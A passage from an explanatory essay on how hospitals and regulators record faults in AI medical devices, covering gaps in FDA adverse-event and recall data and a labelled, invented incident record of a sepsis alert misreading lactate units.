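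Any evidence of a repair will usually be in the manufacturer's words. No standard field records whether the fix reached the hospital or whether anyone checked other patients.

Even the standard fields are often empty. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning and found information missing from four important fields, at very different rates. It counted fields that were blank or contained "No information" as missing, and fields that contained "Not applicable" as complete. Counting "Not applicable" as complete is fair when a question doesn't apply, but a hurried reporter who writes it everywhere also produces a complete report, so the reports may contain even less useful information than the count suggests.

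Reports about AI are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards* searched several regulators' databases and found that the naming systems for devices have no codes specific to AI. The researchers had to adapt their search to each database and sort many reports by hand. They also tried text-analysis software, but it wasn't accurate enough. A hospital that wanted to know whether others had seen the same fault in their sepsis alert would face the same problem and have less time to search.

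MAUDE also can't be used to calculate how often a device fails. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* points out that the database is incomplete and sometimes inaccurate, and that an unknown number of events are never reported to it. If one image reader has ten reports and another has 100, the second might just be in ten times as many hospitals.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* combined MAUDE reports up to August 2024 with recall data. It sorted the reported problems into 27 broad categories, one of them for software, and noted for each device whether anyone had reported a problem in that category. This is a sensible way to compare devices when report counts are unreliable. But it treats one report the same as a hundred, and the software category may include both wrong predictions and frozen screens, which need very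 different repairs.

Recalls are better evidence that someone acted. A software recall often means an update or a warning to users rather than withdrawal from the market. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, 182 times in all. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Manufacturers evidently find and address some faults, often early, though it's unclear from these figures how many of the recalls began with a hospital's report.

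A recall also doesn't prove recovery from an error. The FDA's rules provide for checks that customers have received the recall notice and acted on it. A hospital can pass such a check by installing the update, without looking for patients who had already received wrong results.

Hospitals' own records provide more direct evidence. Skye Aaron and colleagues (2019) read the comments that clinicians had typed when overriding 120 rule-based alerts at one American health system. Each alert had at least ten comments. The comments showed that 62 of the alerts were broken and another 13 could be improved. Counting the comments did slightly worse than chance at finding the broken alerts. Searching for words that suggested annoyance worked much better, and 16 of the 20 alerts it ranked highest were broken.

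This is good evidence that free text from users can reveal faults, even when there is too much to read in full. It also supports keeping a comment box next to the list of standard reasons. But the alerts followed fixed rules, which an engineer can inspect and correct line by line. An engineer may not be able to tell so clearly why a machine learning model was wrong. The study also measured only how many broken alerts the comments uncovered, not whether patients were safer after the repairs.

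None of these studies compares hospitals that record recovery with hospitals that record only errors, so the case for recording recovery rests mainly on reasoning. That case is strong for faults that affect many patients, because someone has to search for the other affected patients. For a one-off slip that a doctor corrects before anyone acts on it, a full record probably isn't worth the time.

### A complete record

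The following invented record describes a false sepsis alert that a doctor accepted at an American hospital. The patient was a 74-year-old woman with heart failure who had come in short of breath. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. Laboratories report it in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) or milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the mg/dL figure is about nine times the mmol/L figure.

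The last column shows what American device law requires the hospital to report after a serious injury. "Proposal" marks the fields that go beyond this.

| Field | Entry | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Sepsis alert, version 4.2, threshold 30 | The device's identity is; the version and threshold are a proposal |
| Time and place | 4 March, 02:10, Ward 6 | The date is; the rest is a proposal |
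| Input | Pulse 112, temperature 37.4 °C, lactate 14.4. The laboratory had sent 14.4 mg/dL (1.6 mmol/L, which is normal), but the software read the number as mmol/L | Proposal |
| Output | "High risk of sepsis", score 71. The screen showed the lactate without a unit | A description of how the device was involved is; the exact output is a proposal |
| User's action | 02:25: the doctor accepted the alert and ordered antibiotics and two litres of fluid | Proposal |
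| Detection | 04:40: a nurse saw the patient's oxygen level falling. 04:55: the doctor opened the laboratory report and noticed the unit | Proposal |
| Harm | Fluid in the lungs, life-threatening; three days in intensive care | Yes |
| Correction of care | 05:00: the doctor stopped the fluid and gave a drug to remove it. 08:30: a senior doctor ruled out sepsis and stopped the antibiotics | Yes, as the patient's follow-up or treatment |
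| Correction of the system | 05:30: the hospital switched the alert off and nurses returned to scheduled checks. An engineer saved the logs, then corrected the unit conversion | Proposal |
| Copies of the error | Staff removed "sepsis" from the list of diagnoses and sent intensive care a corrected transfer note | Proposal |
| Other patients | The same analyser had supplied results for 30 other patients since its update at 18:00 on 3 March. Eight had triggered alerts. Doctors found no sepsis in five of the eight and stopped antibiotics in two | Proposal |
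| Notification | The patient and her daughter, the laboratory and the developer on 4 March; a written report to the developer on 9 March; an anonymous report to a Patient Safety Organization on 20 March | The written report to the developer is, within 10 working days; the rest is a proposal |
| Proof of recovery | Patient: breathing without extra oxygen on 8 March. Record: a search found no remaining diagnosis of sepsis. System: see below | Proposal |

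Software could fill in the system, time, input, output and user's action. People have to supply the rest, and the search for other patients will probably be the hardest part. Staff could do that search here only because the hospital had stored the source of each blood result. Otherwise, they would have had to review everyone with a high score.

To show that the system was safe to switch back on, the hospital tested it in two ways. It first gave the software two invented patients who differed only in the unit of their lactate result, and both received the same score. It then reran the scores of all 31 patients with the correct unit. The six false alerts, including the one for the woman with heart failure, disappeared, and the three true ones still fired.

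The three true alerts matter because a careless repair could have stopped all nine alerts. Herrmann describes a similar check in industry. An operator who wants to raise the threshold of a system that predicts pump failures can look up past cases in which it was right and see whether it would still have given a warning at the new threshold. Three true alerts are too few to show that the sepsis alert works well, so the hospital should also run it on the records of earlier patients with confirmed sepsis.

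In Europe, the manufacturer would have to report this incident to the national authority, and the hospital's reporting duties would depend on national law. From August 2028, the AI Act's duties on logs and incidents should also apply. The table lists telling the patient as a proposal because American device law doesn't require it, but other laws may. England, for instance, has a legal duty of candour after serious harm.

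The developer must do more than the hospital. If it changes the software to reduce a risk to health, it must usually report the change to the FDA within ten working days, and device quality rules require it to check that its corrective actions work. But it can check only its own product. The conversion error arose between the laboratory's analyser and the alert, where each supplier could reasonably think the other was responsible.

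The hospital should therefore name one person to keep the record open until every field has an entry. In this case, she would check the units of incoming lactate results daily for two weeks. If another result arrives in the wrong unit on the ninth day, she should add it to the same record instead of starting a new one, so that the next engineer can see that the first repair failed.
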